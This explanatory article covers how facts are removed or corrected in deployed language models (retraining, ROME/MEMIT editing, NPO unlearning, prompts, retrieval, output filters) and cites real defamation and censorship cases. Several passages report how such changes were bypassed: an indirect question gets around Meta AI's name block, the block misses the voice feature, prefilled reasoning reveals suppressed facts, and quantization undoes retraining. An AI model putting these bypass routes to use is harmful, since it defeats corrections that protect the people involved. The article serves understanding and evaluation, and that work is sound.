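# Removing and Correcting Facts in Deployed Language Models: What Happens When the Change Can Be Bypassed

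## How facts are removed or corrected after training

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until its predictions fit the text. Companies then build the model into chatbots, search engines, writing tools and customer-service systems. After training ends, people find their private details in the model's answers, publishers ask for their text to be withdrawn, officeholders change, and some of what the model produces turns out to have been false from the start.

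Developers can remove or correct facts after training through knowledge editing or unlearning. Knowledge editing changes a small part of the parameters so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Either change can hold when a user asks a plain question but fail when the user rewords it. How well it holds depends largely on whether the developer changes the training data, the parameters, the text given to the model with the question, or the answer before it reaches the user.

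One invented example can illustrate all four. Ilse Varnholt is a bookkeeper in a small town. When a user asks about her, a chatbot generates the false statement that a court convicted her of fraud. She wants the statement removed.

### Why there is no record to delete

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can pick out one piece of information in a language model's parameters and cleanly delete it, because the parameters do not come in units that a person can read. The chatbot's operator therefore cannot correct the information about Varnholt by editing one entry, as they could in a database.

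The model is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between word positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that the feed-forward part behaves much like a lookup table, in which patterns in the input act as keys and each key calls up a value that makes certain next words more likely.

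Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a language model looks up a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its internal states. They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one clean internal state at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward parts contributed up to 6.6 points and the attention parts only 1.6.

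Recall of a simple fact seems to rely on feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the moment when it processes the end of a name. But those layers hold no separate record for Varnholt, because the same numbers also help recall every other subject, and the answer is a sum over many layers.

Removal leaves nothing of a fact to recover, whereas suppression stops the old fact from appearing in answers to some questions but leaves whatever produced it in the model. Researchers now call both "unlearning", and Bogen and colleagues count most of the methods for generative models as suppression.

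### Changing the data and training again

The most thorough method is to remove the offending documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Nothing in the new model can then derive from those documents. This takes a great deal of computation, because the developer discards the original training run and starts over. Someone also has to find everything that should be removed. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of finding every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens.

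Exact unlearning methods guarantee the same result as retraining without the deleted data, but use less compute. In the best-known scheme, SISA, the developer splits the training data into N separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their outputs to answer questions. To delete data, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it, which takes about 1/N of the compute of full retraining. The developer doesn't need to test whether the data's influence is gone, because the other models were never trained on it.

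A developer must choose this scheme before training starts. Bogen and colleagues name Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, as one that nobody can convert afterwards. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge such schemes rarely practical for modern language models because they need a special training set-up and much more storage. Liu offers a more modest alternative. Many providers retrain periodically anyway, so they could collect deletion requests and honour them all in the next run, though Varnholt might then wait a year.

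Whether retraining without a document would help Varnholt depends on where the false statement came from. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced models' false statements back to the training data and sorted them by origin. In some cases, the data contained the correct fact but the model still got it wrong. In others, the data contained a false statement, or a true one that lost its meaning out of context. In the rest, the data contained neither the correct fact nor a false one, and the model had over-generalised. If a blog accused Varnholt of fraud, retraining without the blog may well fix the problem. If a newspaper accurately named her as a witness in someone else's fraud trial, deleting the article would remove a true document from the training data. If the model assembled the claim from what it learned about bookkeepers and court reports in general, there is no document to delete.

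*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that the usual training objectives lead to false outputs even when the training data contain no errors. Retraining a model without particular documents removes their influence but not the model's ability to guess. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still generate it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

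Approximate unlearning methods try to bring an existing model close to what retraining without the removed data would have produced, usually by adjusting its parameters. They do not guarantee that the two models are equivalent.

### Writing a new fact into the parameters

Knowledge editing also changes existing parameters, one fact at a time. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For Varnholt, the subject is her name, the relation is "has a criminal conviction for" and the object is "fraud". An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object.

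ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng, Bau and colleagues built on their search for the lookup, treats one matrix in a middle feed-forward layer as the lookup table. The matrix W takes in a key k, a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and gives out a value Wk, a list of numbers that carries properties of the subject. ROME replaces W with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

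The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $k_*$ is the key for the subject. ROME computes it by placing the name after 50 short random pieces of text and averaging the layer's internal activity at the name's last fragment, so that the key does not hang on one sentence.
- $v_*$ is the value that should come out for that key. A search finds the list of numbers that makes the model most likely to complete the prompt with the new object, with a penalty that keeps completions of "Ilse Varnholt is a" close to what they were.
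- $W k_*$ is the value that comes out at present, so $v_* - W k_*$ is the gap the edit has to close.
- $C$ is a table of how keys usually vary together, which the ROME team estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse, $C^{-1}$, plays down the directions that many subjects share.
- $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale.

When the new matrix is applied to $k_*$, the fraction cancels and the output is exactly $v_*$. For another subject's key $k$, the output shifts by the same gap multiplied by $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k \,/\, (C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*$, which is near zero if $k$ has little in common with Varnholt's key and larger if the two are similar. The correction is called "rank one" because it is one column times one row, and it changes nearly every number in the matrix a little. The people most at risk of collateral changes are therefore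 those whose keys resemble Varnholt's.

Three tests follow almost directly from this, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still lists them as the traditional ones. Efficacy, or reliability, measures whether the edited prompt now gets the new answer. Generalisation measures whether paraphrases of the prompt also get it. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of an update on Mexico's president, which should also change the answer to "Who currently leads Mexico?" Locality, or specificity, measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. In Varnholt's case, the model would still have to report the convictions of actual fraudsters, and its answers about whether her colleagues have convictions would have to stay the same.

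ROME did well by these measures. In a test that inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL one at a time, the false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases for the edited prompt and 96.4% for paraphrases. On prompts about related subjects, the correct answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary further training (fine-tuning) on the same facts also reached 100% efficacy, but its locality fell to 40.4%. These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, which is a weaker test than reading what the model writes, so they can overstate how well an edit holds in use.

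An edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A user who asks which local bookkeepers have fraud convictions may therefore still get Varnholt's name after a successful edit to the sentence that begins with it. It is also unclear what should replace the conviction in the edited sentence, since "nothing" does not fit there. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) points out that editing redirects a prompt to a new target rather than removing the old information. The paper tests three kinds of target: the bare word "dummy", a wrong answer, and an evasive reply that acknowledges the topic. A wrong answer would not satisfy Varnholt, because the model already gives a false one about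 her.

ROME's developers meant it as an instrument for studying how models store facts, and it edits one fact at a time. For larger numbers Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers (six of them in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters) and computes many edits together. The change to the matrix in each layer is

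$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, R holds the gaps between the wanted and the present values, and $C_0$ stands for the keys already in use, with a weight that decides how strongly to protect them. ROME forces its one fact to come out exactly. MEMIT looks for the smallest total error over old and new facts, so each new fact may come out slightly off.

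After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on locality, compared with 83.5% on locality before editing. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, all three scores were about 50%. The MEMIT run took 7.4 hours on a workstation, or under three seconds per fact, far less time than retraining would take.

Both methods remain standard points of comparison, although they do worse on newer tests. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for two groups of facts. In the group where ROME did better, its reliability dropped from 0.83 after one edit to 0.32 after 20 and 0.06 after 100, while MEMIT's dropped from 0.85 to 0.70 over the same range. *ALOE* (2026) applied long runs of edits to two Llama models and found that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their efficacy on the ROME team's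 own collection of false facts. One correction for Varnholt looks feasible with little compute, but a company that regularly needs such corrections may find that these methods become unreliable as edits accumulate.

### Training a fact away

Unlearning methods usually don't need a new object to replace the old one. The developer assembles a forget set, the data whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, the data whose influence it should keep. For Varnholt, the forget set would contain sentences that link her to fraud, and the retain set might include her true employment history and reports about real fraud cases.

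The basic method is gradient ascent. During training, the developer lowers a loss for each pair of prompt x and answer y, namely $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to that answer. Gradient ascent raises the same loss on the forget set. Put as something to minimise, averaged over the forget set (FG), it is

$$L_{GA} = E_{FG}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

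Running training backwards on certain examples is meant to undo their effect. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) objects that this is not a true inverse of training, and it is certainly messier in practice. The loss uses a logarithm, which has no lower bound, so it keeps falling as the probability of the unwanted sentence approaches zero. Each further step changes the parameters about as much as the one before.

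Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that removing facts by gradient ascent leads to what they call catastrophic collapse. The model's general performance drops quickly to zero and its output turns to gibberish. Forgetting improves briefly, then gets worse too. In their smallest task, gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth step, and its results then declined steeply. A developer could stop at the best step, but that step varies from case to case with no discernible pattern.

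Their remedy, Negative Preference Optimization or NPO, changes the loss to

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,E_{FG}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning, and β is a positive number that the developer sets. The ratio compares the current probability of the unwanted answer with its probability before unlearning. Because of the added 1, the loss cannot fall below zero. The name comes from preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of better and worse answers, though NPO uses only the worse ones.

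The benefit shows in the size of each step. An NPO step is a gradient ascent step with a weight on each example:

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and NPO does the same thing as gradient ascent. With β = 1, w falls to about 0.18 once the probability of the Varnholt sentence is a tenth of its old value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. Training therefore almost stops pushing down sentences that are already very unlikely, which protects the rest of the model. With a smaller β, w falls later. At β = 0.1, the setting in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), w is still 0.89 at a tenth and reaches 0.02 only when the probability has dropped by a factor of 10^20. A drop that large is plausible for a long answer, because its probability is a product over all its fragments. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes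 gradient ascent again.

Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple classifier, that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Most methods also add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set. In the experiments with language models, adding this term improved both forgetting and general performance, up to a point.

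Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles a model that never had the forget set, and retained utility (or model utility) measures how well it still does on everything else. The usual benchmark is TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a reference model without the ones to be forgotten. They compare how strongly the two models favour true answers over false ones across the forget set. Forget quality is calculated as the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the models, and a value above 0.05, meaning no clear difference, counts as meaningful forgetting. When the task was to forget 10% of the invented authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed this threshold and kept most of the model's utility.

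Comparison with a reference model can show that unlearning has made the right answer far less likely than it would be in a model never trained on the fact, which a simple check for the old answer would miss. In Hossain and Kagal's runs on TOFU, the reference model, which had not been trained on the authors to be forgotten, still gave the right answers an average probability of 0.148, presumably because some of them are easy to guess. After gradient ascent the figure was around 10^-35, utility was zero, and forget quality was far below the threshold. ROME with the "dummy" target did pass on forget quality, at 0.121, but its utility was 0.153, against 0.614 for the reference model. No reference model exists for Varnholt, so nobody knows what a model that had never been trained on text about her would produce when asked about her.

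NPO also does not specify what replaces the old answer. On TOFU, the usual result was a fluent sentence of the same form with wrong details. That is harmless for an invented author, but if the chatbot replaces "fraud" with "tax evasion" in its answers about Varnholt, the developer has met NPO's objective and Varnholt is no better off.

Many of the methods researchers test now derive from gradient ascent and NPO. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests both alongside methods from 2026, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) still introduces gradient ascent as a standard baseline. Researchers disagree about whether the two methods remove anything. In their review *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify both as removal-intended, meaning that their designers want the knowledge out of the parameters, but also discuss findings that many such methods act like suppression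 in practice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also raises the possibility that the information has only moved to other parts of the model.

### Changing the text that arrives with the question

A chatbot's developer usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see, along with the user's question. Many products also use retrieval, which means the system looks up documents when the question arrives and gives them to the model too. Developers can use either one to change what the chatbot says without changing the model's parameters.

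A developer could instruct the model to make no statements about Varnholt's criminal record, or use retrieval to supply a short correction whenever her name comes up. Neither requires training, and the change can take effect immediately, but the model must process the extra text with every question it accompanies. Hossain and Kagal tested a related method, in-context editing, which places worked examples of the desired answers before the question. With wrong answers as the target, it reached a forget quality of 0.249 and a utility of 0.473 on TOFU, the best combination in their comparison. They note that the method leaves the weights unchanged, which limits it wherever users can get at the information the model still holds.

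Bogen and colleagues call system prompts generally imprecise. Telling a model to pretend ignorance works best for famous subjects. For a private person like Varnholt, the instruction has to state the information the model should withhold, and that text can then leak into an answer. Liu raises this problem with the example of an obscure person's address. An instruction about Varnholt and fraud gives the model the words "Varnholt" and "fraud" together, possibly for the first time.

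Retrieval has a different weakness, since the correction helps only when the system finds it. A question about "the bookkeeper in the embezzlement case" may not match the entry under Varnholt's name, and the model then answers from its parameters as before. Bogen and colleagues also cite work on "ununlearning", in which information in a user's prompt restores knowledge that developers had removed. That problem affects every method described so far, including full retraining.

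### Filtering the answer

The last place to make a change is the model's output. An output filter is a separate check that can block or replace the finished answer without changing the model. It may be a list of forbidden phrases or a second, smaller model that classifies answers. Developers can put a similar check on incoming questions. A filter is much cheaper than any kind of training, and its owner can correct it in an afternoon.

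It is hard to choose what an output filter should block. A filter that blocks every answer containing "Ilse Varnholt" also blocks true statements about her and answers about anyone else with that name. A filter that blocks her name near the word "fraud" lets through the statement that she went to prison for falsifying accounts. It also blocks the correction that no court ever convicted her of fraud.

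A filter also needs information about what it blocks. In Bogen and colleagues' example, a filter that keeps Spiderman out of a system's output must be able to recognise him, so the system still holds information about him even if the model has none. To block the accusation against Varnholt, the operator has to write it down somewhere, next to her name. The filter is part of the product rather than the model, so anyone who runs the same parameters without it gets the old answer.

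## Which products rely on removing or correcting facts

Ilse Varnholt is invented, but similar things have happened to real people. Since 2023, an Australian mayor, an American law professor, a Norwegian father and an activist in Tennessee have each discovered that a chatbot was generating false stories in which they had committed crimes or other misconduct. Some hired lawyers, and one went to a regulator. The companies' responses are the best public evidence of how they correct facts in products that people use.

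Complaints by individuals make up most of that evidence, but many other products also depend on changing a model after training. Search tools that write their own answers have to keep up with elections, prices and deaths. A customer-service chatbot has to give the current refund policy. Writing tools and music generators can reproduce works they were trained on, and the owners may want those works removed. Some companies that build products on another developer's model want to undo what that developer put in.

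In the cases on record, companies mostly blocked names, let the chatbot search the web, or promised to change the data for the next model. None of them has documented using knowledge editing or unlearning to correct a fact about a person in a live product. The clearest example of a company changing a live model's parameters is R1 1776, which the AI search company Perplexity made to change which questions the model would answer.

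Nobody can estimate from these cases how often corrections fail, because the cases became public only after someone looked up their own name, or saw a screenshot, and complained. The cases leave out corrections that worked unnoticed and false claims about people who never checked. The companies disclose very little, so outsiders usually have to infer the mechanism from the product's behavior.

### Blocking a name

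In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), he asked OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to correct or erase the date. noyb says OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, and that it could filter or block certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

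ROME and MEMIT, which had both been public since 2022, can edit simple facts such as a date of birth. But OpenAI would have to make such edits for everyone who asked, and the published methods work less well as edits accumulate. That may be part of why it offered a block instead. A block is a poor option for a public figure like Schrems, who could have either a chatbot that gets his date of birth wrong or one that produces nothing about him, including his work.

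The complaint also concerned Schrems's request to see what data OpenAI held about him. According to noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent him a reply in June 2024, but noyb considered it incomplete. The case reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator in January 2025.

Around the time of the complaint, OpenAI put a form on its website that people can use to request removal of their personal data. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the form as covering OpenAI's models or products, which leaves open whether a successful request changes a model's parameters or only adds a name to a filter. OpenAI weighs each request against public interests such as access to information. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warns on the form that a request does not guarantee removal from ChatGPT's outputs.

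OpenAI was running a name filter by November 2024. That month, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name David Mayer came up. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect wherever in the conversation a user typed them. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more names, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. It attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user.

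Hood's case is probably the oldest. ChatGPT generated a false claim that Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI ended the dispute by agreeing, within his 28-day deadline, to filter out the false statements. Turley wrote that same month about a false sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had generated, with a citation to a nonexistent Washington Post article. He did not sue, and he told 404 Media that OpenAI never contacted him about it.

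The list did not match the people with legal claims. ChatGPT could name Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the names, but it told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer". That name worked again by 3 December.

Such a blunt filter affects people who have nothing to do with the complaint. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, found that an image with the name in barely legible type could stop a session, and the user might never learn why. Ars Technica noted that a website could use a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

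Inside ChatGPT, the filter blocked the old claims along with everything else. Ars Technica found that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, or in its test site for developers. The filter was evidently part of the ChatGPT application, so a recruitment tool built on the API would not have had this protection when an employer asked it about Brian Hood. Ars Technica did not report what the models wrote about him there, so the case shows a gap in the filter's coverage but doesn't show that the bribery story reappeared.

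By Robby Starbuck's account, a claim did come back. Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025. The complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), sets out the sequence with screenshots and quotations from emails.

On 5 August 2024 a stranger on X posted a screenshot in which Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee that day. When he questioned Meta AI himself, its answers also included an arrest for a misdemeanour. His lawyer wrote to Meta the same day. Four days later a Facebook support address replied that Meta did not see how it could be responsible for the content and suggested that he contact whoever had posted it. That reply would have made sense for a user's post, but Meta's own chatbot had produced this content.

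Meta's outside counsel, who was handling the matter separately, told Starbuck's lawyer on 23 August that Meta had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him and that it considered the matter closed. In early December, more than two months after Meta released a newer model, Llama 3.2, a relative and a colleague of Starbuck's got the riot claim again. Meta later switched to blocking questions about him. By 11 April 2025, the chatbot on Meta AI's website responded to a question about Starbuck only by apologizing that it could not help with the request.

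Starbuck got around Meta's block with one ordinary question. He asked Meta AI who gets the credit for changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and in reply to his next message it repeated the claim that he had been involved in the riot. Meta seems to have checked what users typed but not what the model wrote, since the chatbot could write his name in an answer. ChatGPT's filter stopped the output, so the same question there would presumably have ended in an error message.

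The block did not cover Meta AI's voice feature. Around 21 April, a colleague of Starbuck's asked the feature about him. The answers included the riot claim with new details, such as a guilty plea, and a claim that Starbuck had promoted Holocaust denial. Starbuck then recorded his own conversation with the feature. After he asked pointed questions about whether he was fit to be around children, one answer included a suggestion that the authorities consider removing his parental rights. The riot claim had come up in the colleague's conversation without such prompting.

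Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025, so Meta never had to explain in court what the "enhancements" were or how the block worked. Starbuck now advises the company on bias in its AI systems, as Duffy reported for CNN in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. The lawyers blamed Meta's training data for the claim's persistence, but they were guessing. The model may have stored the claim in its parameters, or, if Meta AI was searching the web, it could have found the claim in screenshots that had been on X since August 2024. Unlearning might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

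### Looking the answer up

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, got a better result without anyone making a correction for him. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, notes that the story was right about his hometown and his having three sons, and that the age gap it gave was close to the real one. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got what noyb describes as a template answer.

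noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model, which would mean changing its parameters. By then OpenAI had already changed something else. ChatGPT could now search the web, and it did so when users asked who somebody was. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT has stopped producing the murder story. OpenAI's reply, as Euronews (2025) reported it, was that the complaint concerned a version that had since gained online search.

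ChatGPT's search feature was a general upgrade, and it helps Holmen because the web contains no report of a murder that never happened. Since his complaint made the news, a search for his name should also bring up articles explaining that ChatGPT made the story up. But this helps only when a question triggers a search, and noyb published no test of what ChatGPT produces about him when it answers from its parameters alone.

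noyb fears that the false information may still be inside the model, and argues that only retraining the whole model could make its removal certain. Even that is probably too optimistic. Nobody has identified a document that the story came from, and if there was none, a retrained model might invent something similar. noyb also points out that ChatGPT by default uses people's conversations for training. The chat in which Holmen discovered the story could therefore have become a source for it.

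The Irish regulator had taken over as lead authority in the case by the end of June 2025. noyb still listed it as pending ten months after the filing.

Starbuck's complaint contains another example of retrieval correcting a false claim. It includes answers about the Capitol riot from ChatGPT and from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Both chatbots consulted news coverage and records of the prosecutions, found nothing to place Starbuck there, and identified Meta AI as the origin of the claim. His lawyers chose which answers to include, and Meta's counsel had said in August 2024 that other AI tools were giving answers similar to Meta AI's. The complaint and Meta's counsel could both be right if the chatbots' answers improved once Starbuck's denials were online for them to find.

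Retrieval is also the obvious way to deal with outdated facts in customer service. A shop or airline that runs a chatbot often rents the model through a developer's API, so it has little or no control over the parameters. But when its refund policy changes, it can update that same day the document the chatbot looks up. The chatbot may still give the old policy from the model's parameters if the lookup fails. The business also can't rely on the developer's corrections, because a filter in the developer's own chatbot may not apply to the rented model, as happened with the ChatGPT names.

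Failures of this sort probably become public less often than defamation does. A customer who is quoted last year's price complains to the shop, and the matter usually ends there. The small number of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence that retrieval has solved the problem.

Companies that run AI search tools have less control over their sources than a shop has over its own policies. If a tool relies on the open web, it can repeat a false statement that appears on many pages, even when the model's parameters don't contain it. Starbuck's lawyers similarly argued that if other companies' chatbots had repeated the riot claim, it was because Meta AI's false answers were already circulating, but they offered no evidence of how the claim would have spread.

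### Leaving it out of the next model

OpenAI has also promised to keep a person's data out of future models. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes one such promise. Someone who had complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023 wanted, among other things, a copy of all the personal data that OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI explained that its training data are not linked to identities, and that it has no index, like a search engine's, for finding data about a particular person. It could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, and had done so without finding anything.

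OpenAI then said that it would filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and would not train on content from their account. Neither step changes the models already in use. OpenAI acknowledged that searching for an identifier would miss some of the information about a person in the training data. For instance, searching for Holmen's email address would not help find whatever led ChatGPT to call him a murderer.

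The case also shows that official statistics can count a complaint as resolved when no fact in any existing model has changed. The complainant wrote in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied. OpenAI replied again, and the regulator asked the complainant to get in touch if the outcome was unsatisfactory. The complainant did not answer, and the regulator recorded the complaint as resolved in full. The second reply may have satisfied the complainant, or they may have given up.

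AI developers have been reassuring musicians that their work can always be removed later, according to *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), an article for the music trade site Hypebot. Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy disputes this, arguing that a contractual promise to remove works from future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. He has set up a Machine Unlearning Research Hub to collect the technical literature. Houghton advises musicians to insist on permission and payment before any training.

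Houghton's article gives no example of a company that made the promise or a song that survived a removal, and it clearly favours the musicians in a negotiation over licences. It also slightly overstates the case by treating removal as currently impossible. A developer that had adopted an exact method such as SISA before training could delete a catalogue, though a musician could reasonably demand evidence that it had done so.

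The article also lists output filters among the developments to watch in audio unlearning. A filter may satisfy a musician who only wants a music generator to stop releasing near-copies of a song, but it would not satisfy one who objects to the company profiting from the training. The contract would need to specify whether the company is offering a filter or unlearning.

### Retraining the model behind the product

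The best-known attempt to remove protected text from a released language model was a research demonstration, not a change to a Microsoft product. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, trained a small version of Meta's Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. They replaced the books' distinctive names and phrases with generic text to work out what a model that had not been trained on them might predict, then trained Llama 2 towards those predictions. The training took about an hour on a single graphics processor. Other researchers later extracted some of the Harry Potter knowledge from the model.

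Perplexity changed a model that its customers were using. It started from R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download. R1 refuses many questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, but DeepSeek had suppressed the facts without removing them. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) supplied the opening words of a DeepSeek model's reasoning, and the model went on to describe the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 in detail.

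To undo the suppression, Perplexity identified about 300 topics that it believed were censored and retrained DeepSeek R1 with around 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It called the result R1 1776. On the model's download page, *R1 1776*, the company describes a check on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human annotators and other language models assessed whether the answers were evasive.

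An outside test partly supports Perplexity. *R1dacted* (2025) used Perplexity's API to test R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored, and found no censorship in the answers. But two OpenAI models, acting as judges, rated only 41.8% and 37.5% of the answers as factually accurate. The exact figures are uncertain because automated judges make mistakes and many of the questions were politically contentious. Still, stopping a model from refusing does not give it correct facts, and someone who reads a confident wrong answer may be worse off than someone who gets a refusal.

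Rager and colleagues found a different weakness when they compared two versions of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. One stored its parameters in a 16-bit format. The other was quantized, meaning its parameters were rounded to 8 bits to make the model cheaper to run. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, while the 16-bit version refused none. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version described the protests and the 8-bit version replied that it could not answer.

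Customers were also getting the compressed version. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals in Perplexity's official API, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had deployed the compressed model there after evaluating the uncompressed one during development. Rager and colleagues describe the problem as temporary on their project page, and they report in the paper that Perplexity had fixed it by 8 April 2025, but they do not explain how.

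However, *R1dacted* found no refusals through the same company's API. The two papers appeared in the same month, and most likely *R1dacted* either collected its answers after the repair or tested a larger version of the model. An outside test of an API applies only to the version running at the time, and the company can change that version without notice.

An online post, *The "uncensored" Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers a guess about why compression undid the retraining. If the retraining had moved the parameters only slightly, rounding could have moved many of them back. The post does not test this by measuring how far they had moved.

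R1 1776 is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a corrected fact, since Perplexity was trying to bring information out and Varnholt wants a false statement removed. But Perplexity retrained an existing model until its answers changed, which is what noyb asked OpenAI to do for Holmen. The retrained model passed a test of more than 1,000 examples, but Perplexity's customers were then using a compressed version that had gone back to refusing.

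## What the law asks of a change to a model

noyb brought Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway. Among other things, the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation correct or erase data about them. A language model has no entry for anyone to change or delete, so European regulators have had to work out what a company should do instead. They would rather the data left the model altogether. But they also accept changes that only stop the data coming out, at least in some circumstances, and the French regulator lets companies refuse certain requests because of the cost.

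### The duties behind a request

The GDPR puts these duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 5 requires the controller to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has complained.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, published draft guidance for companies that collect training text from the web. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommends using reliable sources, recording when the data were collected and validating the data before training. These steps might have kept out a blog that accused Ilse Varnholt of fraud, but they would not help if the model put the accusation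 together from what it had learned about bookkeepers in general.

Under Article 16, Varnholt could ask the company to correct the statement, and under Article 17 she could ask it to erase the data. Correction requires a new answer, which the company could supply through knowledge editing or retrieval, while erasure requires removing the old answer, which unlearning aims to do.

The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a survey of how organisations handle erasure requests, also summarises the conditions on erasure. A person needs one of six grounds. Varnholt would probably argue that the company processed her data unlawfully, or object to the processing and ask for erasure on that basis. The other grounds include withdrawn consent and data that the controller no longer needs. The controller can still refuse for any of five reasons, which include freedom of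 expression and the need to defend legal claims, but not the cost of erasing the data. Freedom of expression might well protect a newspaper's accurate report that Varnholt was a witness at a fraud trial, but it is hard to see how it would protect a false claim that she was convicted.

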